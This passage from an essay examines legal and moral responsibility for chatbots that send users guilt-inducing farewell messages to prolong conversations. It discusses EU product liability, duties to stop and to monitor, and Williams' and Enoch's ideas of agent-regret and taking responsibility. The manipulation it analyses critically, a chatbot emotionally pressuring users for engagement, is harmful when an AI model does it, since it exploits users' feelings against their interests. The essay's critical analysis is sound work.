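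The European Commission leaves compensation for manipulation to other laws, such as the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release when deciding whether it is defective. A company can usually defend itself by showing that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. This defence would be weak for guilt-inducing farewells because anyone who read the messages could discover the problem.

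Compensation works best for a small number of serious injuries. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, among other things, but not half an hour of lost sleep. Even if it did, few people would sue over a loss worth a few euros. When a system slightly harms each of a million users, an order to change it would help them far more than a right to sue.

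### A duty to stop once informed

Once a company learns that its system manipulates people, it loses any excuse it had, so the law can require it to stop regardless of what it knew before. California's regulations on dark patterns follow the same reasoning.

What counts as being informed is not always clear. A single angry email might not be enough, but a published audit that names the company's app surely is. Research on other companies' chatbots is harder to classify, because it doesn't prove that this company's chatbot behaves the same way but does give the company a strong reason to check.

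If the duty to stop covers only what a company knows, the company may avoid finding out. An engineer who suggests reading a thousand farewells could create an expensive obligation for her employer. The law therefore also has to require companies to check for harm. The KIDS Act proposal would require them to assess the risks of a chatbot that minors can use before releasing it, and to monitor it afterward. According to Roeingh, the smallest companies would be exempt from the monitoring, although their chatbots can also make a child dependent.

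Neither duty helps people whom the system influenced before anyone found out. They may want the company to acknowledge what happened to them, which it doesn't do just by stopping.

### Taking responsibility

In his essay "Moral Luck", Bernard Williams imagines a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Passers-by will regret the child's death, but the driver will feel something different because he killed the child. Williams calls this *agent-regret*. It isn't guilt, and the driver's friends are right to tell him he did nothing wrong, but they would be disturbed if he agreed at once and thought no more about it. He may want to visit the family or do something for them, though no one could blame him if he didn't know how.

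Agent-regret explains why someone who isn't at fault can still have a different relation to a harm than everyone else does. But Williams mainly describes how a decent person would feel, and the user needs to know whether the company should do anything. David Enoch offers an answer. He thinks that some things lie in the *penumbra* of our agency, neither fully our doing nor completely separate from us. The driver's accident is one example, and what a person's young child does may be another. We aren't automatically responsible for such things, but we can take responsibility for them, and sometimes we morally must. Taking responsibility makes a person responsible, much as making a promise creates an obligation.

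The farewells seem to lie in the company's penumbra. Nobody at the company chose them, but its program selected them and sent them in its product for the company's benefit. On Enoch's view, the company could be required to take responsibility by telling users what happened, apologising and accepting some of the cost of putting things right. If it refused, we could blame it for refusing without blaming it for the messages. This fits the user's sense that she is owed more than a passer-by could offer.

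The idea is less helpful when no particular person is responsible for an influence. A shopkeeper who follows local custom and puts sweets by the till has some connection with the parents who give in, but he couldn't take responsibility for the whole practice alone. Young's notion of a shared responsibility to change a structure fits that case better.

Taking responsibility is also easy to abuse, since companies often announce that they take full responsibility and then do nothing more. A company can't feel agent-regret either, though the people who work there can. Both are good reasons to judge a company by what it does after the announcement. A company risks very little if it apologises but refuses to release its records. If it gives users an honest account of how the messages arose and lets outsiders check that they have stopped, it has made a commitment it could fail to keep.

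### Whether blameless manipulation lets companies off

Critics can object that the idea of manipulation without blame is convenient for companies. A firm that ignored obvious warnings would welcome the conclusion that its algorithm manipulated people and nobody was at fault. A regulator who can end a practice without proving fault may also stop investigating once the practice ends, so careless managers never have to explain themselves.

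The reply is that companies would find it even easier to escape if manipulation required intent. A company that wanted to use guilt could tell a program to maximise conversation time and take care not to read the results. Nobody would ever write an incriminating email. Suppose instead that the law used effects to decide whether a practice must stop, and used fault to decide on penalties. The two approaches would treat four companies quite differently:

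| What happened at the company | If the law requires intent | If effects end the practice and fault decides penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Staff chose guilt appeals on purpose | Liable, if someone can prove the purpose | Must stop and faces a penalty |
| Nobody checked what the program was sending | Probably not liable | Must stop and faces a penalty for carelessness |
| Staff checked carefully but missed the appeals | Not liable | Must stop, with no penalty |
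| Staff discovered the appeals and kept them | Liable only if keeping them counts as intending their effect | Must stop and faces a penalty |

On this comparison, the reply is stronger than the objection, because a requirement of intent most benefits the company that never checked, which is the company critics should worry about most. The objection does show that somebody has to inquire into fault separately, and that regulators shouldn't take a company's word that it was careful.

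A rule based on effects may also lead honest companies to avoid harmless forms of persuasion, because they can't tell in advance how an authority will judge them. Requiring intent gives them more certainty, since they know what they are trying to do. Thresholds such as significant harm reduce this problem, but they leave out most small manipulations.

So far there is more argument than evidence on either side. Researchers could run audits like De Freitas and colleagues' on companies before and after a rule about effects began to apply to them. If guilt-inducing farewells became rarer under such rules but not under rules that required intent, that would favour the reply. Court records would also favour it if they showed that claims often failed for lack of proof of intent even though the harmful effect was well documented. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that this could happen, because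 their software detected exploitation of customers much more reliably than it detected a hidden sales goal.

The objection would gain support if regulators who could act on effects alone rarely went on to investigate fault, or if penalties fell when companies blamed their algorithms. Psychologists could also test how the word "manipulation" affects people's judgements by describing a careless company to two groups, telling only one of them that its chatbot had manipulated users "without anyone intending it", and asking both how severely the company should be punished. If the group told about the manipulation wanted a much lighter punishment for the same carelessness, critics would be right that talk of unintended manipulation protects companies that deserve blame.
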